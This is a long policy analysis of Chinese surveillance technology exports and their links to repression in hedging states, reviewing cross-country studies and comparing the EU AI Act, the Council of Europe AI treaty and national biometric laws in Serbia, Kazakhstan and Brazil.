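Vietnam is the standard example of a government emulating Chinese data law. Erie and Streinz, in *Understanding China's Growing Influence in Global Data Governance*, cite its borrowing from China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law in pursuit of data sovereignty. But a hedging state can take rules from both sides, and Vietnam has also joined the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement based on an American template, which limits its members' freedom to require that data stay at home.

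Brazil is a stronger counterexample. Cities there, including Campinas, installed Huawei face-recognition cameras, but the country's general data protection law resembles the EU's. Serbia also combined a Huawei police network with a data protection law modelled on the EU's. In both countries the rules and the equipment came from different places. However, Brazil's law does not cover public security, so it does little to restrain police cameras.

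It can also be hard to tell where a rule came from, because China borrows rules too. Su and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Sovereignty*, note that scholars widely see China's data protection laws as drawing on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A new consent rule in Central Asia might therefore come from the EU, from China, or from the EU through China. Data localisation, the requirement to store data domestically, is a more distinctive sign of Chinese influence. But Chinese regulators have recently eased their restrictions on sending data abroad, partly to encourage trade, so a government that copied the 2017 law closely could now be stricter than China.

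### Technical standards

Technical standards determine whether equipment from different companies works together. If standards carried political norms, governments would write those standards into procurement rules or national law, and foreign suppliers would build to them. Police would then buy particular functions because the standard listed them.

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, that ZTE, Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were proposing standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explains that a standard reflecting how Chinese products already work gives their makers a commercial head start. Human rights campaigners objected that the proposals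 read more like policy recommendations than technical specifications, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019).

A rule about video compression doesn't restrict what police can do, but a list of recommended uses for face recognition implies that those uses are normal for police. ITU recommendations are voluntary, but the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards, according to leaked documents* reports that developing countries are more likely to adopt them as policy. A ministry without its own engineers has good reason to adopt them.

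The ITU has since published a good deal on surveillance:

- ITU's *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019), approved three days before the press reported the leak
- ITU's *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), which classifies cameras and grades their analytic functions
- ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025), which reached the final comment stage in October 2025 and also covers data security

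The titles alone do not show whether these texts grew out of the leaked proposals or which companies drafted them. The camera grading is the most interesting part, because a ministry could ask for the highest grade and receive functions it had never discussed. It is unclear whether any ministry has done so. Kazakhstan's new national standard for video surveillance would be a good place to look for ITU wording.

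The best example of a Chinese standard spreading through an infrastructure deal is in digital television. Pakistan's long-term plan with China includes speeding up its adoption of the Chinese broadcasting standard. This shows that infrastructure deals can spread technical standards, but a broadcasting format doesn't include rules for how a government should treat protesters.

The ITU also competes with other organizations that set standards for video surveillance, including the International Electrotechnical Commission and ONVIF, an industry forum. ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* reports that ONVIF has worked since 2008 on common interfaces for security equipment and had published 22 service specifications by 2020. A buyer can therefore have compatible equipment without any ITU recommendation. Common standards may even reduce a supplier's influence, since a city can more easily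 replace cameras or software that follow them. The Chinese proposals were also meant to let different companies' surveillance systems work together.

### Habituation

Infrastructure can make a practice seem normal before a law permits it. For example, police install cameras, officials find new uses for them, and residents stop noticing them. Parliament then legalises the existing uses, and ministers argue that a working system needs a proper legal basis. Evidence of this habituation would include that sequence of events, growing public acceptance and, ideally, lawmakers citing the existing system as a reason to allow it.

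Astana had surveillance cameras years before Kazakhstan had a standard for them, and that standard covers face recognition. In Lahore, use of the cameras spread from policing and traffic to the military and intelligence services. Neither case includes evidence of what residents think, so officials may have become used to the cameras while the public had no way to object.

In São Paulo, law constrained the infrastructure instead. In February 2020 a court suspended the city metro's plan to install face-recognition cameras, a contract Huawei was expected to bid for, citing a Brazilian data protection law that would not take effect until that September. In March 2021 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the cameras go ahead. But another court later allowed the city government's Smart Sampa tender to proceed. Serbia is also a counterexample so far to the idea that infrastructure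 carries norms, because years of living with Huawei cameras did not stop people from protesting against the interior ministry's attempt to legalise biometric surveillance.

Habituation is probably the most plausible route because it requires no Chinese intention, but for the same reason it is the weakest evidence of Chinese influence. Cheap cameras from any country could have the same result, and China's contribution may be mainly that its companies and banks make large systems affordable. One person Erie and Streinz interviewed in Pakistan said that Chinese companies adapt to local conditions more readily than European and American ones. Erie and Streinz cautiously conclude that such companies may stress compliance only as far as the host government enforces it. If so, Chinese companies affect local norms less by bringing Chinese rules than by not pressing host governments to have rules.

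### China's own account

Chinese leaders deny that they export a model. In December 2017, Xi Jinping told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would not export its model or ask other countries to copy its methods. In the official view, each state governs its own internet and chooses its own suppliers. China's 2017 strategy for cooperation in cyberspace treats sovereignty as a basic principle, and its 2020 Global Data Security Initiative calls for respect for every country's jurisdiction and right to manage data.

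Much of the evidence supports this account. Su and Zhang note that, unlike the EU, China does not require other countries to align with its data standards. The RCEP, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement that China signed in 2020, lets members decide which restrictions on data they need. Serbia has a data law modelled on the EU's, and Huawei has still sold to its police. If Beijing were making its partners adopt Chinese law, Serbia and Brazil would have different data laws.

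But sovereignty is itself a norm, and China actively promotes it. Serbia joined China, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in launching a "digital economy" initiative under the Belt and Road. Its 15 non-binding principles include full respect for cyber sovereignty and the exchange of legislative experience. China also hosts the annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which by official figures grew from 100 participants in 2014 to 1,500 in 2019. It has barred some Western journalists from the event. Through these efforts, China promotes the view that governments are entitled to control data and that outsiders have little standing to object. This view does not require Serbia to become a one-party state, but it supports the government in any dispute with its critics abroad.

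Erie and Streinz add that the sovereignty on offer is partly an illusion, because a government that relies on Chinese companies for its networks is relying on companies that the Chinese Communist Party influences to varying degrees. Greitens notes that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law would make any user data those companies held available to the Chinese government. There is much less evidence of actual access. As of 2020, Greitens writes, the US government had not published information on whether, or how often, it had seen Chinese suppliers use hidden access to collect data. Erie and Streinz also cite cases in which Didi, Tencent and Alibaba refused official requests for data.

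The phrase "sovereign choice" also doesn't show who makes the choice. Pakistan's prime minister exempted Huawei's Islamabad contract from the procurement rules, and Serbia's interior ministry has not published its contract with Huawei. Beijing did not force either government to choose Huawei, but their citizens had little say in the decision.

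## Do imported surveillance systems increase repression?

Chinese equipment could worsen repression even if no political ideas came with it, because it could help governments that already want to silence their critics do so more effectively. Testing this requires comparing how repressive the buyers became with how repressive they would have become without the equipment, which nobody can observe. Two statistical studies cover enough countries to attempt an answer. One mainly examines who buys surveillance technology and when, and the other estimates how online repression changed after Huawei's projects arrived.

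### Who sells, and to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a dataset of cross-border sales of surveillance AI for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, an April 2025 update of a 2023 working paper. Customs statistics have no code for such products, so the researchers had to find the sales one by one. They started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. Software extracted the exporter, importer, year and company from each text, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 described an actual deal. The researchers then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database.

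One study found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 countries to 136. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Among smart-city deals, the category closest to police camera networks, China had 158 and Germany was second with 124. Germany, the EU's largest economy, is therefore a major seller of these systems as well as a source of rules about them.

The category covers deals as varied as Huawei's safe city in Laos, a Bosch security system for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macau, and an Israeli "digital intelligence" product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. It also includes sales between private companies, because many are subcontracts for governments. Deals count equally whatever their size, because the researchers know the price of only about 5 per cent of them. Among those, the median Chinese deal was worth $22.5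 million and the median deal from elsewhere $21.5 million.

China exports a lot of everything, so its many surveillance deals might only reflect its overall trade. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared the deals with UN trade records for 16 categories of goods linked to advanced technologies such as robotics and genomics. They recorded only whether each pair of countries traded in a category, not how much. Most exporters are less likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than other advanced goods. After adjusting for distance and the size of both economies, the gap was 47 percentage points more favourable to surveillance AI for China than for other exporters. The United States came second, more than 10 points behind.

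This analysis compares deals that companies announced with customs records, which include even routine shipments. Recording only whether two countries trade reduces this mismatch, but an unannounced camera sale is still recorded as no trade.

The researchers also divided importers by their Polity score, which rates political institutions from −10 to 10, and treated countries at 7 or above as mature democracies. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42. American exports did not show this pattern. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern in China's exports, which was similar, though weaker, before 2018, when American companies began to refuse some sales of face recognition.

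### Count and share

The averages behind these results show why it matters how one describes them. They cover the 100 largest economies.

| Average per country, 2008–2021 | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) | Mature democracies (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with all exporters | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| Deals with China | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Deals with the United States | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Deals with other exporters | 5.5 | 14.2 |
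| China's share of all deals | 26% | 9% |

China's share of deals is almost three times as high in the less democratic group (2.2 of 8.5 deals per country, against 1.6 of 18.2), but the number of Chinese deals is only 38 per cent higher. That difference of 0.6 deals per country has a standard error of about 0.5, based on the spread within each group, so in the raw counts it could easily be due to chance.

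Most of the gap in China's share arises because mature democracies, which tend to be richer, sign more than twice as many surveillance deals overall. If the less democratic countries kept their 2.2 Chinese deals but bought as much in total as the democracies did, China's share would be 12 per cent. The less democratic countries buy slightly more from China and much less from everyone else, so the claim that autocracies buy far more from China is misleading. Nearly two-thirds of the less democratic countries' deals are with neither China nor the United States.

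The Chinese tilt remains after the regressions adjust for the size of each economy, so it is probably real. But other suppliers could be as responsible for it as China, since they may find these markets too poor or too controversial.

### Buying in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues also looked at when governments buy. They measured unrest using more than 18 million events from GDELT, an automated database of events in the news. These include sanctions, investigations, demands and threats as well as protests and violence, so the measure captures political conflict in general.

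In autocracies and weak democracies, a sizeable rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal in the same year. The chance was no higher two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. Mature democracies showed no increase. Other advanced goods from China did not follow the pattern, but arms did, which fits the idea that these governments were buying tools of control.

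The result is barely strong enough to take seriously, since the estimates are at most about twice their standard errors. The evidence for a contrast with American suppliers is weaker still. Beraja and colleagues report no significant link between unrest and imports from the United States, but the American estimates are also positive and, if anything, larger, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Governments facing unrest may buy from any supplier willing to sell.

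Installing a surveillance system can take years, as it did in Islamabad, so a system that a government buys during protests is unlikely to suppress them. The government may be preparing for future protests, or using the emergency to push through a plan it already had.

The study's evidence on political consequences is weaker. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in election quality between 2005–2007 and about 2020, when the data end. When the researchers counted only smart-city deals, the estimated decline shrank from 0.56 to 0.21 on their election-quality index and could be due to chance. Imports from the United States were associated with a decline of 0.67, although that estimate is less precise. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of governments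 tightening control.

They also found that one of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter ones. A gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five.

### What happened after Huawei's projects

Carter and Carter studied who buys surveillance systems and also estimated the effect on repression. Their 2025 article covers the world, while an earlier version covered only Africa. It uses AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Indonesia received the most, about $391 million, followed by Uzbekistan with about $150 million and Cameroon with about $100 million, according to *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre.

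Democracies received about 55 per cent of Huawei's projects by value, but excluding Indonesia, almost 70 per cent went to autocracies. Population, low income and earlier Chinese aid predicted which countries received projects. Regime type did not predict this once Carter and Carter adjusted for those factors. Their finding differs from the result for surveillance AI, but the two studies cover different products. Most of Huawei's projects by value were in communications, and some were training programmes.

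Carter and Carter estimated the effect using generalised synthetic control. If a government receives its first large Huawei project in 2008, for example, the method takes countries with the same type of regime that never received one and works out the trends they had in common, such as a general rise in censorship as more people went online. It then measures how closely the recipient followed those trends before 2008. If censorship there had been rising at half the usual rate, the method forecasts that it would have continued to do so without the project. The difference between this forecast and what happened is the project's estimated effect. Carter and Carter required at least five years of data before each country's first project, and adjusted for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity.

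The repression measures come from V-Dem, an academic project that asks experts to rate political conditions in each country. The experts judged how often the government blocks political content online, how thoroughly it monitors social media, how often it shuts down the internet, and how likely it is to arrest people for political posts. The table gives the estimated effects of projects worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean more repression.

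| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for political content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

The average autocracy scores 0.94 on filtering, about the same as Uganda in 2021. The average democracy scores −1.28, about the same as Canada or Germany. The gap between them is 2.22, so an increase of 0.399 is 18 per cent of the gap. Carter and Carter put the overall effect on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 per cent of the gap, and the effect on arrests at about 10 per cent. The effects generally took a year or two to appear. Ten years after a project, the increase in shutdowns had reached about 35 per cent of the gap.

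None of the four estimates for democracies is distinguishable from zero, but this does not show that Huawei's projects had no effect there. The difference between democracies and autocracies is large and clear for filtering and shutdowns. For social media monitoring, the estimate in democracies is half the size of the one in autocracies, and the difference is smaller than its standard error. This evidence therefore does not justify telling a democratic government that its institutions protect people from monitoring.

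### Did the equipment cause the repression?

The most serious objection is that governments buy these systems because they already mean to repress. A president who decided in 2012 to crush the opposition might buy a Huawei network, pass a cybercrime law and start arresting bloggers. Repression would rise above the forecast, and synthetic control would attribute the whole increase to Huawei. The method can adjust for differences between countries that existed before the purchase, but not for a change of intention that happens at the same time. The unrest result supports this concern, since it indicates that some governments buy when they feel threatened.

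Carter and Carter offer some evidence that Huawei's projects themselves increased repression. They found no link between the projects and recent coup attempts. When they withheld several years of data from before each purchase, their method could predict the missing values. The estimated effect on filtering also grows with project size, from 0.279 for projects of at least $250,000 to 0.481 for those of at least $10 million. The delay of a year or two before the effects appear suggests that installation mattered, because a government can arrest people without waiting for new equipment.

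None of this rules out a change of intention. More determined governments may buy bigger systems, and predicting the years before a purchase doesn't show what a leader decided in the year of the purchase.

The results of their supplementary tests are more mixed than the article suggests. Carter and Carter (2024) repeated the analysis in *Online Appendix* using staggered difference-in-differences, a more common method that compares changes in countries that received projects at different times with changes elsewhere. In autocracies the effects on filtering, shutdowns and arrests shrank but remained. The effect on social media monitoring fell from 0.395 to 0.041, which is indistinguishable from zero.

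The Carter and Carter appendix also includes a test for bias among V-Dem's experts, who might assume that repression has increased wherever they see a large Chinese presence. If they do, other forms of Chinese engagement should also appear to increase repression. Carter and Carter conclude that they don't, but their table shows that Chinese official finance in autocracies was associated with significantly more monitoring (0.309) and more arrests (0.186). Some of that finance may have paid for Huawei's projects, which would make the test hard to interpret. The association could also mean that governments become more repressive as they grow closer to Beijing, whatever they buy.

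As a second check on the experts, Carter and Carter used Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom for 2011 to 2023. In autocracies, Huawei's projects lowered the total score by 3 to 4 points out of 100. In democracies, most versions of the test show a gain of almost 2 points, but the one with the smallest projects shows a loss of 3. Most of the tests on democracies used only one year of data from before the purchase, which is hardly enough for a forecast.

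The evidence that Huawei's projects increased filtering and shutdowns in autocracies is fairly good. Such an effect is also technically plausible, since network equipment that can inspect internet traffic can usually block it. The evidence that the projects increased surveillance is weaker, although most of the public debate is about surveillance.

It is also uncertain whether the supplier's nationality matters. Carter and Carter found that wider access to the internet, broadband and telephones did not increase repression, and they conclude that Huawei's projects are distinctive. But they did not run the same test on projects by Ericsson, Nokia or an American company. A decline in elections also accompanied American surveillance exports, which is a reason to doubt that a government with the same intentions would behave better with a Western system.

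### Missing deals and missing outcomes

Both studies depend on deals that became public. Carter and Carter acknowledge that Huawei's contracts routinely include confidentiality clauses, so some countries they treat as having received nothing probably did buy from Huawei. They argue that this makes their estimates too low, because it blurs the difference between recipients and non-recipients. That holds if the missing deals are random, but it may not if journalists and activists are more likely to uncover a contract where repression is getting worse. The data would then contain too many of the worst cases.

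The data on Chinese sales have large gaps. CSIS could document only a small part of the safe-city business that Huawei claimed. The gaps may also be growing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese officials and companies now rarely advertise their links to the Digital Silk Road, because the association became a liability abroad. Future counts based on announcements could therefore show a decline in Chinese sales even if only publicity had declined.

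The data are also old. The data on Huawei projects end in 2017 and those on surveillance deals in 2021, so neither set covers Kuala Lumpur's 2024 contract or Astana's 2025 change of operator. Face recognition has become cheaper and more accurate since 2017, and its effects today could be larger than either study suggests.

More basically, neither study measures what police do with cameras. Beraja and colleagues measure purchases, unrest and the quality of elections, and Carter and Carter measure online repression. A camera network could help police identify thousands of protesters without changing any of V-Dem's four scores, unless it led to arrests for online posts. Carter and Carter think safe-city projects are almost certainly more dangerous than projects like computer training for students, but their data don't separate the two. So the best cross-country evidence on Chinese surveillance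 technology is mostly about telecommunications networks.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not yet filled these gaps. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, combines GDELT's protest data with trade statistics and an Australian database of Chinese technology companies. It finds only limited support for the idea that Chinese surveillance exports reduce unrest, and some indication that they may increase protest in the short term. Its full text is restricted, so its methods are hard to assess. If the finding is right, the systems may not work very well as tools of control. But the number of protests is a poor measure of repression, since a government can provoke more protests by arresting many people.

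Researchers could update the older studies with newer surveys of African purchases, such as the one Nyabiage describes in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*. Carter and Carter have made their data and code public, but no one seems to have published an independent replication of either study.

### Countries with mixed institutions

Both studies classify countries as democracies or autocracies, but many hedging states fit neither category well. In Serbia, for example, an opposition list could win an election even though the security services had used spyware against activists.

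The effect on monitoring in democracies and autocracies depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between them. Carter and Carter count a country as a democracy if it scores at least 0.42 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. In their appendix, they lower the line to 0.33, which moves some of the milder autocracies into the democratic group. The effect on monitoring in that group almost doubles, from 0.203 to 0.394, and becomes statistically significant. Among the remaining autocracies, it falls to 0.210. Much of the increase in monitoring therefore seems to have happened in countries between the two lines, which hold real elections but have weak checks on their governments.

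Imported surveillance systems plausibly increase repression more under governments that still have to win elections than under fully closed regimes. A closed regime already watches its critics by other means and may gain little from better equipment, while an elected government has more reason to monitor people quietly. Carter and Carter similarly note that monitoring is less conspicuous than arrests, and so easier for an elected government to get away with.

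They also tested which safeguards matter. Within democracies, a strong civil society, the rule of law and free media gave the best protection against the use of Huawei's projects for repression. The rule-of-law result can be worked through with the appendix's own numbers. The estimated effect on monitoring is 1.426 minus 1.780 times a country's rule-of-law score, which runs from 0 to 1:

- At a score of 0.6, the effect is 0.36, close to the average for autocracies.
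- At 0.8, it is zero.
- At 0.9, it is −0.18, a slight reduction in monitoring.

These figures are not precise thresholds. The model assumes that protection increases in a straight line, and it uses the method that found no average effect on monitoring in autocracies. The data also include few well-protected countries. According to CDDRL, Freedom House rates only one of Huawei's twenty largest recipients, Costa Rica, as "Free."

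For a hedging government, the same purchase can carry very different risks depending on the state of the country's courts and media, which can change much faster than the equipment. A system that was fairly safe when parliament approved it may be dangerous ten years later under a government that has weakened the judges, and the reverse can also happen. Whether Belgrade's cameras become less dangerous under Serbia's new majority will depend largely on how quickly it can strengthen the institutions around them.

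## How far do European rules reach into hedging states?

European law could provide stronger safeguards around systems like Belgrade's. The EU's AI Act restricts police face recognition in its member states. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, has the European Court of Human Rights and a new treaty on AI. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe but not the EU. Kazakhstan, Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia belong to neither.

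### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act forbids police to use "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, stresses that the ban applies only if a system meets every condition. It must identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database, and it must do this live, in a place open to the public, for law enforcement. Otherwise the system usually falls under the Act's lighter rules for "high-risk" AI. The ban does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face or a shop's own search for thieves. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a typical banned use, in which police install mobile face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people.

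The European Parliament had supported a full ban on live biometric identification in June 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The final text lets police use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected or convicted of serious crimes that are listed in the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

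Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has first passed its own law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. The law must set out which exceptions the state allows, for which crimes, and how police apply for permission. In a member state without such a law, police may not use live identification at all.

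A police force with such a law still has to take several steps:

- It assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database.
- It gets approval for each use from a court or an independent authority, which has to limit the time, the place and the people concerned.
- In an emergency it can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, it must stop and delete the data.
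- Two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
- It notifies the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products of each use.

Two limits on the ban matter outside the EU. First, it covers the use of live identification but not its sale, so a company can sell police a system that they are rarely allowed to use. The Act does ban the sale of systems for some other practices, such as building face databases by scraping images in bulk from the internet or from camera footage. Second, the Act doesn't apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service can operate under different rules from the police.

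### Recorded footage, and the new dates

The rules are looser when police match faces in recordings than when they do so live. If police film a march and check every face against a watchlist as people walk past, that is live identification. It still counts as live if they hold the video back for a few minutes, because the Act's definition includes short delays meant to get around the ban. If they want to know two days later who threw a bottle at an officer, they can run that one face through a database without approval, since the European Commission's *Article 26* exempts the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. To search other recordings for the same man, they need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They may not run all the marchers' faces to see who was there, because every search needs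 a link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person.

The Verfassungsblog commentary *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asked in its subtitle whether the ban on live identification was much ado about nothing. The worry is reasonable, because a government that wants to punish people for attending a protest can identify them afterwards. The rule against untargeted searches is therefore more important for protesters than the better-known live ban, but it takes effect much later.

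The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the police ban but delayed the rules on recorded footage from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on live identification by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules on matching recorded footage | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules, for police systems already in service by then and not significantly redesigned | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

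A police force inside the EU that already matches faces in recordings may have until 2030 to comply with the AI Act. In the meantime, EU data protection law allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and national law permits it.

### Four ways EU rules travel

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the way the EU's market spreads its rules abroad. A company follows EU rules everywhere if it can't afford to leave the European market and if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok gives the EU's data protection regulation as the prime example, because many multinationals extended their compliance with it to other parts of the world.

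Police cameras don't fit this model well. Suppliers configure each system for its buyer, so selling Belgrade a version without European limits costs them almost nothing, and a ban on use does not change the product. Product requirements might spread more easily. From December 2027, new remote identification software for the EU market must be able to record each search automatically, including the database used, the images that produced a match and the people who checked the result. If a supplier built one version for all its customers, police in Serbia would get the log too. The log would be a gain in Belgrade, where outsiders have no record of how police use the cameras, although the ministry would still decide who sees it.

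The Act also applies to foreign users if someone uses the system's output inside the EU. In theory, this covers a Serbian face match that Belgrade sends to police in Zagreb, but the rule covers very little in practice because the Act exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police under an agreement with adequate safeguards.

A state now outside the EU would be bound by the police ban only if it joined. Serbia would have to apply the ban on joining, unless it negotiated a transition period, and its police would need a new national law before they could use any of the exceptions. Serbia could keep Huawei's cameras on its streets and the same software on the servers, as long as police kept to the limits on using that software. Until it joins, the ban is only a standard the European Commission uses to assess Serbia's progress.

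Trade and data agreements affect policing less directly. The EU's partnership agreement with Kazakhstan treats human rights as an essential element, which in principle allows either side to suspend parts of the agreement after a serious breach. The EU has mostly used such clauses after coups, so it would be surprising if it invoked one in a dispute over surveillance cameras.

Data agreements give the EU more leverage. The Commission can declare that another country protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send Europeans' data there freely. It must first consider how easily that country's police and intelligence services can access the data. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the arrangement with the United States in 2020 over such access. But this leverage applies to data that leaves Europe, not to the footage Bahia's cameras record of people in Bahia. In September 2025 the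 Commission published a draft decision in Brazil's favour, even though Brazil's data protection law excludes public security.

The last route is voluntary copying, in which a parliament adopts parts of an EU law because it admires them or because copying saves work. Any country can copy the EU's limits on police cameras, but its government also chooses what to leave out, and limits on its own police are an obvious candidate. Of the four routes, only accession and copying can limit how foreign police use cameras. Market access might change some of the software, and trade and data agreements mostly give governments a reason to legislate.

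### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks before and during use, and consider a ban or moratorium on uses they judge incompatible with human rights. For systems that could significantly affect those rights, they must document relevant information and give people an effective way to complain. A state that took this documentation duty seriously would have to produce much of the information that Serbia's interior ministry has kept secret.

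The treaty covers public authorities, including police, and companies that act for them. Parties choose how to deal with other private companies, and the EU has declared that it will use the AI Act for this.

States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. The national security exemption does not extend to ordinary policing, but a government can easily describe the surveillance of protesters as a security matter. Even exempt activities must still comply with the state's existing obligations under international human rights law.

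The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch government's treaty register, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification does not count towards the three.

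Serbia has not signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Its neighbours Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and North Macedonia have, as have Ukraine and Moldova, and all six also want to join the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced Albania as the 21st signatory in June, a month before Serbia helped to found WAICO. Kazakhstan, Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia have not signed either, but this is little evidence of their views, because they did not take part in the negotiations, and states that did not take part can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force.

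### Glukhin v. Russia

A court judgment already gives people in Serbia some of the protection that the treaty promises. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration using such an object.

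Glukhin argued that police had used face recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the metro. He couldn't prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record such searches or tell him about them. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used it, taking into account how hard this was for him to prove, how quickly they had identified him, and that the government offered no other explanation.

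The Court then found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that face recognition is highly intrusive, that live use needs the strongest justification, and that a state needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. Russian law had almost none of these. His offence was minor and his protest peaceful, so the Court saw no pressing need for the technology. It did not prohibit all police use of face recognition.

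The Glukhin judgment is against Russia, but the Court applies the same principles to every state in its system. Like Glukhin, the Serbians fined after the 2021 road blockades cannot show how police identified them. The judgment makes this lack of evidence less of an obstacle, because the Court may believe the applicant when a government keeps no records.

The Court is slow, however. Glukhin waited almost four years after his arrest for a judgment, and by then Russia had left the Council of Europe. Applicants also have to try the national courts first. The judgment does not directly protect anyone in Astana, Salvador, Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur.

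### Police biometrics in Serbia, Kazakhstan and Brazil

Serbia still has no AI law, so its data protection law governs police use of biometrics. In the commissioner's view, that law gives the interior ministry no legal basis for face recognition. This leaves Serbia in much the same position as an EU member state that has not legislated for any of the AI Act's exceptions. But a simple majority in the Serbian parliament could create a legal basis with far looser limits than the Act allows, as the two withdrawn drafts tried to do.

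Kazakhstan's AI law, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed in November 2025, took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules for high-risk systems will apply. Several of its prohibitions resemble the EU's, including bans on social scoring and on sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. But some of the bans do not apply where another Kazakh law provides otherwise, and the law appears to have no equivalent to the AI Act's requirement that a court or independent authority approve each live biometric search.

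The case of the Kazakh blogger Sanzhar Boqaev illustrates the difference between the AI Act and Kazakh law. Under the AI Act, stopping someone because a camera matched him to a database entry reading "civil activist" would almost certainly be illegal, since being an activist fits none of the exceptions. The Kazakh ban on biometric sorting would probably not protect Boqaev, because it concerns guessing someone's views from their face, and the database already contained the label.

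Brazil's main AI bill, Bill 2338 of 2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The Senate's version resembles the AI Act more closely than Kazakhstan's law does. It bans live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions. Police may use it in a criminal investigation if a judge approves beforehand, there is reasonable evidence against the person and no other means of proof is available. They may also use it to look for victims and missing people, and to catch people in the act of committing a crime punishable by more than two years in prison.

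The last exception, which is the widest, covers recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants, with no minimum sentence. This is mainly what Bahia already does when it matches faces in the street against open warrants. Brazilian judges can also order people jailed for unpaid child maintenance, so the exception could extend to people wanted over a debt, whereas the AI Act's list is limited to serious crimes. The bill would give Bahia's system a legal basis without changing much about how it works.

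### Does a law on paper change a working system?

At best, an EU-like law stops police from switching a function on. Serbia's data protection law seems to have done this with live face recognition, which the interior ministry tried twice to legalise. But the cameras stayed, and the data protection commissioner's finding did not make the ministry publish its contract or let outsiders check the servers.

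Brazil's data protection law affected one camera project, when a court cited it in suspending the São Paulo metro's planned face recognition system before it came into use. Bahia's cameras, which were already running, continued to operate. Kazakhstan's law is too recent to judge fairly, although the country's police were already using face recognition when it took effect.

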